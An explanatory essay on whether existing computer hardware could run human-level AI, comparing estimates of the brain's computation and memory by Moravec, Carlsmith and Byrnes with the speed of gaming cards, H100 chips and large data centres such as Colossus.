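# Is existing computer hardware enough to match human abilities?

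## What does it mean to say that today's computers are powerful enough?

Some researchers hold that the computers we already have could do nearly everything at which people still beat machines, if only someone had the right program for them. The name for this claim is hardware sufficiency: for a given skill, some program running on existing machines would match people at it. Take sewing. Garment workers join sleeves to T-shirts all day long, yet the computer scientist Tim Dettmers (2025), in *Why AGI Will Not Happen*, still counts that job among the unsolved problems of robotics. The computer that would steer the robot is hardly slow. The graphics card in a high-end gaming PC of 2023 does about 83 trillion arithmetic operations a second, by the figure that the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes (2023), in *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, uses. If the robot still fails,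 the computer may be too slow after all, or nobody may yet have the program that would put those operations to use. (The mechanical hand may also be too clumsy, and no computer would cure that.)

### Speed, memory and programs

The usual measure of computing power, or compute, is FLOP/s, the number of floating-point operations (FLOPs) a machine does each second. One FLOP is a single addition, subtraction, multiplication or division of two numbers. *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith 2020), a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, gives about 10¹⁴ FLOP/s for the V100, a processor that then cost around $10,000, and about 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s for the supercomputer Fugaku, which cost around $1 billion.

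Being able to do many operations per second is of little use if the data doesn't reach the processor in time. Memory is the amount of information a machine can hold ready for use, and memory bandwidth is the number of bytes a processor can fetch from it each second. Carlsmith reports that when the neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich simulated a brain, he lacked the 10,000 terabytes needed to store the strength of every connection, so his program had to regenerate the brain's anatomy at every time step. Gaming cards have little memory bandwidth relative to their arithmetic speed. The one Byrnes discusses, Nvidia's RTX 4090, fetches about 10¹² bytes a second, so it has to do about 80 operations for each byte it fetches or leave part of its arithmetic capacity unused.

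"Program" here covers both software that people write by hand and software that a machine learns. A learned program, usually called a model, consists mostly of numbers called parameters. Byrnes roughly estimates that a network that plays chess better than any human has fewer than 50 million of them. Training is the computation that uses data to adjust the parameters until the model does its job. Running the trained model is also called inference. Training can take vastly more computation than a single run. ResNet-152, a program that labels photographs, needs about 10¹⁰ FLOP to label one picture and took about 10¹⁹ to train, according to Carlsmith. At its full rated speed, the gaming card would label the picture in about a ten-thousandth of a second and complete the training in about 33 hours.

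### Four claims

People who say that computers are powerful enough may mean any of four things:

1. The largest existing clusters (thousands of processors wired together) could run a program that matches people.
2. One consumer graphics card could run such a program.
3. Existing machines could also train that program, or find it in some other way.
4. More hardware, with today's methods, would be enough.

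Serious forecasts of the computing power needed fall between a single card and a cluster thousands of times as powerful. By early 2023, the median forecast from 108 people on the forecasting site Metaculus was that running an AI on a par with humans would take 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s five years after its first demonstration. Fugaku's nominal speed exceeds that, and matching the forecast figure with gaming cards would take about 3,600 of them. Byrnes thinks the forecast is too high by a factor of at least 3,000 or so, even though he has a more demanding kind of AI in mind than the forecasters did. The difference matters to him because governments might be able to monitor a program that needs thousands of high-end processors, but would have a much harder time monitoring one that runs on a gaming PC. About 130,000 of these cards had already sold when he wrote.

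A computer can be powerful enough to run a program that nobody is able to find. A memory of 16 megabytes, tiny by present standards, holds about 134 million bits, so it has 2 to the power of 134 million possible contents. Suppose that one of them is a program that matches people at some skill. The machine is powerful enough to run it, but nobody could ever find it by trying every possibility. People would need a method that narrows the search, either understanding or a training procedure that moves towards the goal in small steps, along with the data and computation for it. Algorithmic sufficiency means having such a program or being able to find one with known methods. Carlsmith similarly distinguishes the FLOP/s that suffice for a task from the FLOP/s that suffice under "findability constraints", meaning limits on what training and engineering could produce.

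Whether today's methods could match human abilities with more hardware is a separate question. In a written conversation in late 2021 between Ngo and Eliezer Yudkowsky, two writers on the risks of AI, Yudkowsky recalled that the techniques that beat people at chess had failed at the board game Go, and that winning took new ones. A method can level off below human skill, and then ten times as many processors improve it very little, even if a better program could run on one of them. Byrnes holds roughly this combination of views. He gives 75% odds that one gaming PC could run a human-level AI, but he is also "quite confident" that such an AI needs important new ideas. He is less sure that the easier test on Metaculus requires them, because he can imagine a scaled-up version of today's language models passing it by brute force, though such a model might be far too large for a PC.

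### Who claims what

The roboticist Hans Moravec made the best-known early forecasts of this kind. In 1998 he asked when machines would be powerful enough to approximate the human intellect, and Carlsmith reports that he regarded computer power as "the pacing factor for AI". On that view, the program follows fairly soon after the hardware. Yudkowsky's *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021) pokes fun at the idea in an invented dialogue with the Moravec of 1988, whose book *Mind Children* projected strong AI for about 2010. Strong AI did not arrive that year, but we cannot tell from this alone whether Moravec set the hardware requirement too low or whether the machines were fast enough and the program was missing.

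Carlsmith, a philosopher by training, thinks it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s would be enough to perform tasks as well as a human brain does, given the right software, "which may be very hard to create". His claim, like Byrnes's, is only about the computing power needed to run an AI. For his question, Byrnes supposes that people already know how to build an AI with the scientific ability of the mathematician John von Neumann and have had about three years to make it efficient.

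Dettmers, by contrast, argues that physical limits, above all on moving data around a chip, will prevent AGI (artificial general intelligence, a program that matches people in all areas, which for him include physical work). Much of his case concerns the end of improvement in graphics processors. If he is right about that, it weakens the case for relying on more hardware. It does much less to weaken the claim that existing machines could run a better program, for which his point about moving data matters more. In The MAD Podcast's *The End of GPU Scaling?* (2026), the computer scientist Dan Fu disagreed with Dettmers, arguing that present systems still leave a great deal of performance unused.

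Yudkowsky has made the most extreme claim. Richard Ngo asked him how much more people could get out of existing hardware by improving algorithms alone. Yudkowsky replied, in a passage Byrnes quotes, that a superintelligence could probably get human-equivalent general intelligence, at human speed, out of a 286, an Intel chip from 1982. He would not be surprised if human programmers' ingenuity eventually topped out at "AGI on a home computer from 1995", but he did not know whether getting close to that would take a hundred years or a thousand. So a computer could be powerful enough in this sense long before anyone knew how to write the program.

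Byrnes knows of no written argument for the claim, and he relays one objection to the 286 and adds another. The first is that a 286 is too slow to see in real time, which takes at least a few operations on every pixel of every frame. Video of 640 by 480 pixels at 30 frames a second contains about 9 million pixels a second, while a typical 286 ran at 6 to 12 million clock cycles a second and spent two or more cycles on most operations. But a program could make do with less. An image of 100 by 100 pixels, ten times a second, comes to only 100,000 pixels a second, so the objection is stronger against sharp, smooth vision than against general intelligence with poor eyesight.

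Memory looks like the more serious problem. A 286 can address only 16 megabytes, and better programming can't raise that limit. Byrnes has a hunch that the world is too complicated for 16 megabytes of knowledge to support human-equivalent behaviour, and he thinks the chip is too slow to work out afresh whatever it could not store. His upper limit for what an adult brain stores, which he raised in 2024, is about 100 gigabytes, some 6,000 times as much. A mind may need less than that upper limit, so his view remains a hunch, though a reasonable one. Both objections concern the 286. The home computer of 1995 had a faster processor that could address far more memory, and Byrnes doesn't pursue that version of the claim because he thinks it makes no practical difference.

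### Hardware overhang

There is a hardware overhang if existing machines could support much more capable programs than anyone has yet written or trained. Byrnes calls this a "compute overhang". Some people call it an "algorithmic overhang", but others would take that phrase to mean the reverse, that good algorithms exist but machines are not yet fast enough to run them.

The overhang matters because, if it is large when someone finds the program, anyone with ordinary hardware could run many copies almost at once. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, argued in 2023 that AGI would arrive more gradually if it came early, since there would be less overhang. Byrnes answers that if a gaming PC is enough to run AGI, the overhang already exists, and hurrying to build AGI would do little to avoid it.

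### Enough and required

Nobody has a program that matches human abilities, so researchers look for evidence in the human brain, the one system known to have them. This assumes that computation can in principle do what a brain does. Carlsmith adopts this assumption without defending it and lists the physicist Roger Penrose, in work from 1994, among those who reject it. Penrose starts from Gödel's incompleteness theorem, according to which any consistent set of formal rules rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. He argues that mathematicians can see that such statements are true, so their insight cannot come from following any fixed set of rules. Critics answer that the argument fails because people have no guarantee that their own reasoning is consistent. If Penrose is right, no number of FLOP/s would give a machine mathematical insight, though it is unclear what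 that would imply for physical tasks such as sewing on a sleeve.

Even under this assumption, the brain can show us only how much computing power is enough, not how much is required. Carlsmith compares the problem to building a bridge when you know of just one other bridge across the river. If that bridge has 100,000 bricks, you know that 100,000 are enough, but a better design might use half as many. In the same way, if the brain's work comes to some number of FLOP/s, a machine with that many could do it too, given a suitable program, but a better program might need far fewer. To show that a number is required, one would have to rule out every possible program that gets by on less. The pixel objection to the 286 is an argument of this sort about a single ability, but using a coarser image weakens it.

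The computing power that is enough for a task can far exceed what the task requires. Byrnes gives an example from video games. The Super Nintendo, a console released in 1990, ran at about 3 megahertz. A programmer who tried to imitate it perfectly on a PC, including its circuit timing, struggled to reach full speed on a 3-gigahertz processor. Less exact imitations had played the same games on 25-megahertz PCs in the 1990s. Taking 3 gigahertz as the requirement would therefore have overestimated it by a factor of more than a hundred. An estimate that follows the brain's biology closely could overshoot in the same way.

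Yudkowsky goes further and doubts that the brain is any guide to how much computation the first AGI will use. In his conversation with Ngo, he said that we know roughly how many watts people and AI systems use, and that the two figures are almost unrelated. He expects the same to be true of computation once anyone knows how AGI works. Ngo was not persuaded that more detail always favors Yudkowsky's view of AI, since looking more closely at how humans pulled ahead of chimpanzees had moved him away from it. Yudkowsky's objection is to predicting how much computation a future system will use, so the brain is still an example of an amount that is enough.

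Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who advised on Carlsmith's report, expected that for at least some tasks the brain's methods are close to the best possible and use most of its resources. Carlsmith did not investigate this. If Christiano is right, a machine with far less computing power than the brain could not match it on those tasks, whatever program the machine ran.

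## How much computation does a human brain perform?

Neurons don't do floating-point arithmetic, so nobody can measure a brain's FLOP/s directly. Researchers instead estimate how much arithmetic a computer would need to do the brain's work. Moravec started from the retina, the sheet of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, because robot vision programs could already do a similar job.

### From the retina to the whole brain

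A human retina has about 100 million neurons, and its results leave the eye along about a million nerve fibres. Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, took each fibre to report on one small patch of the image, signalling either an edge (the light differs from the light next to it) or a movement (the light has just changed). That makes a million detections per image, and the retina gets through about ten images a second. Robot vision programs needed about 100 instructions for one such detection. So the retina's work comes to

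1,000,000 detections × 100 instructions × 10 images a second = 1,000,000,000 instructions a second,

or 1,000 MIPS, where one MIPS is a million instructions a second. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina. Moravec multiplied and arrived at 100 million MIPS, or 10¹⁴ instructions a second. An instruction is not quite the same thing as a FLOP. Katja Grace (2015), of the research project AI Impacts, converted the figure with a formula fitted to real computers and got about 3 × 10¹³ FLOP/s.

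Moravec's estimate for the retina and his scaling factor are both open to doubt. Carlsmith points out in his shorter summary, *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes to Match the Human Brain* (2020), that besides detecting edges and movement, retinas anticipate where a moving object will be, signal when something expected fails to appear, and adapt to changes in lighting. Moravec's scaling factor of 100,000 is based on size. Using his figures for neurons instead (100 billion in the brain, 100 million in the retina) gives a factor of only 1,000, and an estimate of 10¹² instructions per second for the brain. Carlsmith considers mass, volume, neurons, synapses and energy use, and arrives at factors from a thousand to a million. Applied to Moravec's retina estimate, these give 10¹² to 10¹⁵ instructions per second.

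Moravec's estimate allows 1,000 instructions a second for each of the brain's 100 billion neurons. He concedes that this is probably too few to simulate a neuron, which can produce 1,000 finely timed pulses a second. He instead had in mind efficient programs that reproduce what a thousand neurons achieve together.

He also checked the result against chess, but the check provides very little support for it. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, used special chips to process moves at a speed equivalent to 3 million MIPS, about a thirtieth of Moravec's figure for the brain. The two played about equally well, so the estimate fits if Kasparov could apply a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess. Nobody has measured that fraction. Moravec only calls it plausible, and in *Power and Presence* (1998) he adds that hardly anyone else could reach it. If the true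 fraction were a three-thousandth, the same match would imply a brain a hundred times as powerful. The check also depends on how well IBM's engineers wrote their program. If it had played equally well with a hundredth of the computation, Moravec's reasoning would have produced an estimate a hundred times lower.

### Other parts, other programs

Carlsmith calls this approach the functional method. It involves finding a part of the brain whose job a computer can do, estimating how much computation the computer needs to do it, and scaling that up to the whole brain. It is one of four methods in his report, and he tried it again with newer programs.

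By 2020 researchers had trained deep neural networks (programs that pass numbers through many layers of simple units) to predict how the retina's output cells respond to natural images. Carlsmith guesses that such a network would need 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ FLOP/s to cover all million output cells, at least ten thousand times Moravec's estimate for the retina. Scaling this up to the whole brain gives 10¹⁶ to 10²⁰ FLOP/s. He is very unsure of these numbers. The networks may do far more arithmetic than the retina's task requires, since nobody has shown that their particular designs are necessary. Moravec's edge detectors, on the other hand, leave out part of what the retina does. Such a large disagreement about the retina is a reason to doubt estimates that scale up from it to the whole brain.

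An estimate based on the visual cortex, which processes signals from the retina, starts much lower. EfficientNet-B2, a network that sorts photographs into 1,000 categories, uses about 10⁹ FLOP per picture. People can recognise about ten pictures a second, so the network would need 10¹⁰ FLOP/s to match them. Carlsmith puts the visual cortex at 1 to 10% of the brain's neurons. If the visual cortex only sorted pictures, scaling up by neuron count would give 10¹¹ to 10¹² FLOP/s for the whole brain. This estimate has to be raised, though nobody knows by how much, because the visual cortex does a good deal more, including prediction, learning and some of the processing behind movement, and because the networks of 2020 made mistakes that people don't make.

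Language models allow a similar estimate. In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, Byrnes guesses that one pass through GPT-3 (OpenAI's 2020 language model), together with one learning step, takes about 3 × 10¹¹ FLOP. He loosely compares this to a 0.3-second thought in the tenth of the cortex that deals with words and concepts. Those guesses imply 10¹³ FLOP/s for the whole cortex, though Byrnes used them to make a different point, that GPT-3 seems to do more thinking per FLOP than the brain does. The estimate for the brain is only as reliable as the comparison between a pass and a thought.

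### Counting the brain's signals

Carlsmith puts most weight on what he calls the mechanistic method, which starts from the brain's parts. A neuron signals by sending a brief electrical pulse, or spike, down a long fibre called the axon, which branches and meets other neurons at synapses. When a spike reaches a synapse, it can release chemicals that make the next neuron more or less likely to fire. The strength of this effect is the synapse's weight. Much else happens inside a cell, but it can affect what a person does only if it changes the signals the cell sends to other cells. A model that reproduces those signals accurately can therefore leave the rest out.

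The calculation has two steps:

10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses × 0.1 to 1 spikes a second = 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ arrivals of spikes at synapses each second

10¹³ to 10¹⁵ arrivals × 1 to 100 FLOP for each = 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s

The brain uses too little energy for its neurons to average 100 spikes a second, the rate several older estimates assumed, though some neurons can fire faster than that. The neuroscientist Peter Lennie calculated in 2003 that an average of even 1.8 spikes a second per neuron would take more energy than the whole brain normally uses. One FLOP is enough for each spike arriving at a synapse if the spike simply adds the synapse's weight to the voltage of the receiving neuron. The upper figure of 100 FLOP leaves room for more complicated effects. The engineer Rahul Sarpeshkar, for example, allows 40 FLOP for how a spike's effect unfolds over 20 milliseconds.

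Byrnes would use the low estimate at every step. He thinks 10¹⁴ synapses and 0.1 spikes a second are the better guesses, and he is comfortable with one FLOP each time a spike reaches a synapse, which gives 10¹³ FLOP/s. He considers 10¹⁴ FLOP/s a very conservative upper bound on what a human-level AI would need.

Counting the spikes that arrive at synapses leaves out the computation needed to determine when each neuron fires. The amount depends on how often the simulation updates each neuron. A neuron may fire only once in several seconds, but a program that updates it every millisecond performs thousands of updates in between. The simple units in most artificial networks need about one FLOP per update, or 10¹³ FLOP/s for 10¹¹ neurons at 100 updates a second. Izhikevich's model reproduces many of the firing patterns of real neurons with 13 FLOP per millisecond for each neuron, or about 10¹⁵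 FLOP/s for the brain. The Hodgkin–Huxley equations, a classic description of how ions flow through a neuron's membrane, need 120 FLOP for every tenth of a millisecond, or about 10¹⁷ FLOP/s for the brain. Carlsmith believes this is more detail than the task requires, and he uses it as his upper figure. If the synapses also had to be updated every millisecond, whether or not a spike had arrived, there would be 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁸ updates a second, which would have to be multiplied by the number of FLOP in each update.

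Learning requires additional computation, because experience changes the weights. In one classic family of models, a synapse strengthens or weakens depending on the activity of the neurons it connects, and each change takes perhaps 3 to 5 FLOP. The method engineers use to train most neural networks roughly doubles the computation needed to run them. Either would fit within 100 FLOP per arrival. But no one knows how the brain learns, and the neuroscientist Konrad Kording suggested to Carlsmith that it may also adjust its ion channels (pores in the cell membrane), which far outnumber its synapses. Carlsmith counts learning among the largest uncertainties in the estimate.

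Carlsmith lists estimates made since 1989, ranging from about 10¹² to 10¹⁷ operations a second. Nearly all of them multiply the number of synapses by firing rates, as he does, and they differ mainly in the numbers they use. Their agreement with his estimate is weak evidence for it, because they would all be wrong if a spike at a synapse is the wrong thing to count.

### Limits from energy and communication

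Physics offers a ceiling that requires almost no neuroscience. According to Landauer's principle, which the physicist Rolf Landauer proposed in 1961, erasing one bit of information gives off heat of at least kT ln 2, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the absolute temperature. At body temperature that is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. A brain runs on about 20 watts, or 20 joules a second, so it can erase at most about 7 × 10²¹ bits a second. (The researcher Anders Sandberg published a limit of 1.6 × 10²² in 2016, having used a smaller value for the energy per bit. At this level of precision the difference hardly matters.)

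Turning this into a limit on FLOP/s requires assuming that whatever the brain does in place of a FLOP erases at least one bit. That assumption may be wrong, because Landauer's principle sets no minimum energy for operations that lose no information, and a physical process can use very little energy yet take a vast amount of arithmetic to simulate. Carlsmith thinks it unlikely that the brain's tasks require more FLOP/s than the limit allows, but he doesn't consider the method conclusive.

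An upper bound also does not show how far below it the brain falls. The physicist Anthony Aguirre, arguing for high requirements on Metaculus, wrote that he would be surprised if evolution had not come within a couple of orders of magnitude of the Landauer limit. Byrnes replies that much of the brain's energy is spent on things other than computation. For example, an uninsulated axon uses energy along its whole length to carry a spike, but moving a bit erases no information. A typical spike in the cortex dissipates 10¹⁰ to 10¹¹ kT, and Byrnes does not believe that each one represents millions of FLOP of necessary computation.

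Some evidence supports his view. Simon Laughlin and colleagues estimated in 1998 that synapses and cells use 10⁵ to 10⁸ times the thermodynamic minimum energy. Dividing the ceiling by those factors gives 7 × 10¹³ to 7 × 10¹⁶, which is inside the range Carlsmith got by counting spikes. The calculation is loose because Laughlin's group studied the energy cells use to handle information, not the energy needed for arithmetic.

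Carlsmith's fourth method, the communication method, starts from how much neurons communicate with each other. AI Impacts estimated that signals in the brain cross 1.8 × 10¹³ to 6.4 × 10¹⁴ connections a second. It then looked at a few computers for which both communication and arithmetic speeds were known, and found about 1.7 billion crossings for every trillion FLOP. A brain with the same ratio would perform roughly 10¹⁶ to 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. Carlsmith has not vetted these figures and mainly hopes that others will develop the method further.

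This method is less independent of the mechanistic method than it looks, because AI Impacts' range for the traffic is exactly the product of its own estimates of synapses and firing rates. Both methods therefore count the same events. This one gives a higher answer because it uses nearly 600 FLOP per event, which is the ratio in machines built for other purposes. A brain stores information in the same synapses that process it, and there is no particular reason to expect it to share that ratio.

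### How sure anyone can be

Carlsmith thinks 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is more likely than not to be enough, and gives less than a 10% chance that more than 10²¹ FLOP/s is required. The first number is in the middle of his mechanistic range. He takes the visual-cortex estimates as weak evidence that the range isn't much too low, and the neural networks for the retina as even weaker evidence that it is much too low.

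These probabilities are degrees of belief. Carlsmith formed them after consulting more than 30 experts, and he warns that his choice of experts may have favoured low figures. Some of them told him that views on the subject, sometimes including their own, come partly from gut feeling or from the tradition in which a person trained. Neuroscientists also disagree about the burden of proof. Some start from a simple model that has worked and want evidence before adding detail, while others start from the full complexity of the cell and want evidence before leaving anything out. Because so little is known about what most circuits in the brain are doing, the answer depends heavily on the starting point.

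### The case for a bigger number

Much of the case for high figures rests on what a single neuron can do. Neurons receive most of their input on branches called dendrites, which can do more than pass signals along to be added up. Some produce their own spikes. David Beniaguev, Idan Segev and Michael London tested how complicated the result is by training artificial networks to imitate a very detailed computer model of one large neuron from the cortex. As Carlsmith describes their work, they needed a network of seven layers, each with 128 channels, to predict the neuron's spikes to the millisecond. Most of the difficulty came from one kind of receptor, the NMDA receptor. When they removed its currents from the model, a network with a single hidden layer of 128 units was enough.

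Running the seven-layer network takes about 2 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/s. Running one for each of the brain's 10¹¹ neurons would take 2 × 10²¹ FLOP/s, or about 5,000 supercomputers as fast as Fugaku. There are several reasons to think this total is too high. Only about 10 to 20 billion of the brain's neurons are in the cortex, and if only those are this complicated, the total falls to between 2 and 4 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s. The researchers describe the size of their network as an upper limit, since a better search might find a smaller one. They also required great precision, and it is unclear whether the brain depends on the exact timing of every spike. Carlsmith was cautious about the result partly because it then came from a single unpublished study. The journal *Neuron* published the study in 2021, after peer review.

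Even if predicting a neuron takes a big network, the neuron may not be able to do everything the network can. Similarly, forecasters may need a supercomputer to predict a hurricane, but they couldn't use the hurricane to run other programs. Beniaguev and his colleagues proposed a good test of whether a neuron can match the network, which is to teach a living neuron a task that a network of this size can do, such as recognising handwritten digits. If the neuron could learn the task, that would cast serious doubt on simple models of neurons. Christiano told Carlsmith that he was very sceptical that it could.

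Dario Amodei, who advised Open Philanthropy and later co-founded the AI company Anthropic, has a more general argument that dendrites can't add much computation. A model of a neuron with 1,000 inputs and no dendrites does 1,000 additions and one final step, of perhaps 10 FLOP, that turns the sum into an output, for a total of 1,010 FLOP. If the inputs are instead divided among ten branches, each branch adds up 100 of them and applies a 10-FLOP step of its own. The branches use 1,100 FLOP and combining their results takes another 20, for a total of 1,120. The second neuron can do more interesting things with about a tenth more arithmetic. Because a dendrite is a tree, it can't have more of these steps than it has inputs, so if each step takes 10 FLOP, the total can rise by a factor of about 11 at most.

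However, the argument compares two models that update equally often, while Carlsmith's low estimates count computation only when a spike arrives. Having to update a hundred branches every millisecond could raise those estimates a hundredfold. Shaul Druckmann, one of the neuroscientists Carlsmith consulted, was not persuaded by the argument in any case.

Counting chemical processes can also produce high estimates. Besides the chemicals that cross a synapse, neurons release substances that drift through the surrounding tissue and alter the behaviour of whole groups of cells. Inside each cell, networks of proteins interact. In 2002, the philosopher Paul Thagard counted proteins as processors and estimated that the brain performs 10²¹ calculations a second. Upinder Bhalla, who studies the chemistry of synapses, has suggested a lower figure of a million "computations" a second for each neuron.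 That would come to 10¹⁷ a second for the brain, though one of his computations may not equal one FLOP.

Some of these chemicals matter because they can change how an entire circuit responds, but Carlsmith doubts that they add much computation to an estimate that already covers spikes and learning. They diffuse slowly, and many of their signals reach a whole population of cells at once. The signals can also be rare. By one estimate, a nerve ending may need about 400 spikes to release a single packet of one of the larger signalling molecules. Carlsmith reasons similarly about glia, the brain's other cells, some of which respond to activity at individual synapses. Glia are about as numerous as neurons, so if each took as much computation to model as a neuron, the total would only double. They may need less than that, since by one estimate each uses about 3% as much energy as a neuron.

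The highest figures come from people who want to copy a particular brain. In a 2008 study of whole-brain emulation, meaning a simulation faithful enough to behave as the original would, Sandberg and the philosopher Nick Bostrom estimated the cost at different levels of detail. Carlsmith and Grace report these figures:

| What the simulation follows | FLOP/s |
|---|---|
| Populations of neurons | 10¹⁵ |
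| Individual neurons and their spikes | 10¹⁸ |
| Electrical activity within each neuron | 10²² |
| The chemicals of each cell's metabolism | 10²⁵ |
| The states of protein complexes | 10²⁷ |
| The random behaviour of single molecules | 10⁴³ |

In an informal poll at a 2007 workshop on brain emulation, most participants seemed to think that emulating a brain would require a level of detail somewhere between individual spikes and metabolism. The participants had come because the project interested them, yet the computation required varies by a factor of ten million across that range.

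### Copying the parts or doing the job

The brain and its abilities are the same in every row of that table. The computation required rises by a factor of 10²⁸ from top to bottom because the simulation copies more of the brain's machinery. Byrnes illustrates this by comparing two ways to multiply numbers on a laptop. The laptop can multiply them directly, or it can simulate a pocket calculator's chip, transistor by transistor, while the simulated chip multiplies them. Both methods give the same answer, but the simulation is slower by many factors of ten.

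Byrnes also mentions a program that simulates every transistor in very old video games, which makes it more detailed than even the exact imitation of the Super Nintendo. In 2011, the fastest computer available could not run *Pong*, a 1972 game with two paddles and a ball, at full speed in that program.

Byrnes thinks that a program using the brain's learning methods directly could need perhaps 100 times less computation than one that simulates neurons, though he says he isn't justifying that number. A few small circuits illustrate this kind of saving. Locusts jump away from approaching objects with the help of a neuron whose branches and cell body seem to multiply by using logarithms. A programmer could write that multiplication in a line or two of code, without modelling the ions. In the stomach of crabs and their relatives, about 30 neurons produce the rhythms that drive the muscles, and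 Carlsmith suspects that a program could generate such rhythms without modelling neurons at all. But Eve Marder, who studies that circuit, warns that much of its biological detail helps it switch smoothly between rhythms, which most computer models can't do, so a program that produced only the rhythms would leave out part of the circuit's function.

This saving therefore requires knowing what a given part of the brain does, and for most of the brain nobody knows. Even perfect access to the brain might not be enough to find out. In 2017 Eric Jonas and Kording applied the standard methods of neuroscience to a simulation of the 6502, a simple microprocessor from the 1970s, in which they could observe and alter anything. They found interesting patterns but not how the chip organises its processing. Byrnes lists a related worry first among his own doubts, that AI researchers might miss some principle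 that lets the brain work with little computation, and make up for it with brute force. A human-level program could then need a thousand or more times his estimate, even though a more efficient one was possible.

Raw speed can be of little help without that knowledge, as the roundworm *C. elegans* shows. It has 302 neurons, and biologists have had a map of their connections since 1986. If each neuron needed a network as large as the one that Beniaguev's group trained, which is surely more than a worm's neuron needs, all 302 would take about 6 × 10¹² FLOP/s, less than a tenth of what one gaming card can do. Yet by 2020 nobody had built a simulated worm that behaved like a real one across a wide range of situations.

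## Do existing machines have the speed and memory of a brain?

Counting spikes at synapses gives an estimate of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s for a brain, and Carlsmith thinks 10¹⁵ is more likely than not to be enough. A single data-centre AI processor can do 10¹⁵, so existing machines are probably fast enough. Memory is harder to judge, because estimates of how much a brain stores differ by a factor of a thousand or more, and because a fast chip can spend most of its time waiting for data.

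### Speed

The usual yardstick is the H100, a data-centre chip that Nvidia launched in 2022. It does about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s when it multiplies large grids of 16-bit numbers, which is most of the work in running a modern AI model. By 2025 the AI company xAI had roughly 200,000 chips of this generation at Colossus 1, its data centre in Memphis, according to OODA Loop's *xAI's Colossus 2*. Together they could do

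200,000 chips × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s = 2 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s.

Larger sites have opened since. The research institute Epoch AI follows them through satellite images and permits, and expresses their capacity as a number of H100s. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* projected 1.4 million H100 equivalents for xAI's next site, Colossus 2, in 2026. That looks about right. The record for a single site stood at 100,000 in September 2024 and has doubled every seven months, by Epoch AI's count, which works out at about 1.3 million by November 2026. In that month Epoch AI's *AI data centers* described Colossus 2 as the largest in the world. (In electrical power, Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) puts Amazon and Anthropic's site at New Carlisle first, with 1,037 megawatts against 946. Some chips get more arithmetic out of a watt than others.)

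The table shows each machine's speed divided by Carlsmith's figure for the brain, 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, and by the top of his range. The rack in the third row holds 72 of Nvidia's newer GB200 chips.

| Machine | FLOP/s | Brains, at 10¹⁵ each | Brains, at 10¹⁷ each |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 4090 gaming card | 8.3 × 10¹³ | 0.08 | 0.0008 |
| H100 | 10¹⁵ | 1 | 0.01 |
| Rack of 72 GB200s | 1.8 × 10¹⁷ | 180 | 1.8 |
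| Colossus 1, early 2025 | 2 × 10²⁰ | 200,000 | 2,000 |
| Colossus 2, 2026 (projected) | 1.4 × 10²¹ | 1,400,000 | 14,000 |

The gaming card's figure is for ordinary 32-bit arithmetic. The card runs a few times faster on large matrices of lower-precision numbers, so the gap between it and the H100 is smaller than the table shows.

Only the highest estimates of the brain's computation are beyond these machines. Carlsmith thinks a brain's tasks are very unlikely to require more than 10²¹ FLOP/s, which Colossus 2 would exceed. If every neuron needed a network as large as the one Beniaguev's group trained, the brain would require 2 × 10²¹ FLOP/s, slightly more than Colossus 2 could provide. The world's AI chips were equivalent to more than 15 million H100s in January 2026, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026). That is 1.5 × 10²²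 FLOP/s, roughly what Sandberg and Bostrom thought it would take to simulate the electrical activity inside each neuron of one brain. Simulating the chemistry of the brain's cells would take 10²⁵ FLOP/s, more than all those chips together could provide.

### Moravec's forecast

In 1998 Moravec predicted that machines that could run his 10¹⁴ instructions a second would be cheap in the 2020s. He thought humanlike machines would make economic sense once their "brains" cost about $1,000. The RTX 4090 went on sale in 2022 for $1,599, or about $900 in 1998 money, not counting the rest of the PC. Its 8.3 × 10¹³ FLOP/s is close enough to his figure. By Grace's conversion, a machine would need only 3 × 10¹³ FLOP/s, which an earlier gaming card, the RTX 3090, passed in 2020. Moravec also correctly expected supercomputers to be more than powerful enough within a decade. In 2008 IBM's Roadrunner became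 the first to pass 10¹⁵ FLOP/s.

Moravec's prediction about memory did not come true. He allowed one byte for each of the brain's 100 trillion synapses, or 100 terabytes. He expected machines to have that much because memory had grown in step with speed throughout the history of computing, with a typical machine having about one megabyte for every million instructions a second. He attributed this to buyers, who weighed whether their next dollar was better spent on speed or on memory. At that ratio, an RTX 4090 would have 83 terabytes of memory, about 3,500 times the 24 gigabytes it has.

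Moravec noted exceptions such as video processors, which have a lot of speed for their memory. A gaming card is a video processor. He wrote that a machine with this imbalance seems fast but can only run small programs. Disks don't solve the problem, because they are too slow. A handful of them can hold 100 terabytes, but a fast solid-state drive reads around 10 gigabytes a second, and at that rate reading all the data once would take nearly three hours.

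### How much a brain has to store

The missing memory matters only if a brain's work needs 100 terabytes. In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, Byrnes argues that it needs vastly less. He estimates that perhaps a tenth of the cortex holds the kind of knowledge a language model also has, such as grammar, vocabulary, celebrity gossip and entomology. GPT-3's 175 billion parameters take up 700 gigabytes at four bytes each, and he guesses that engineers could compress them to 100 gigabytes with little loss. He also guesses that GPT-3 holds a hundred times as much of this knowledge as any one person. That leaves about 1 gigabyte for a tenth of the cortex and 10 gigabytes for the whole. He checks this against a second estimate. Someone who permanently stored 100 bits every second for 25 years would also end up with 10 gigabytes, and that rate seems rather high to him.

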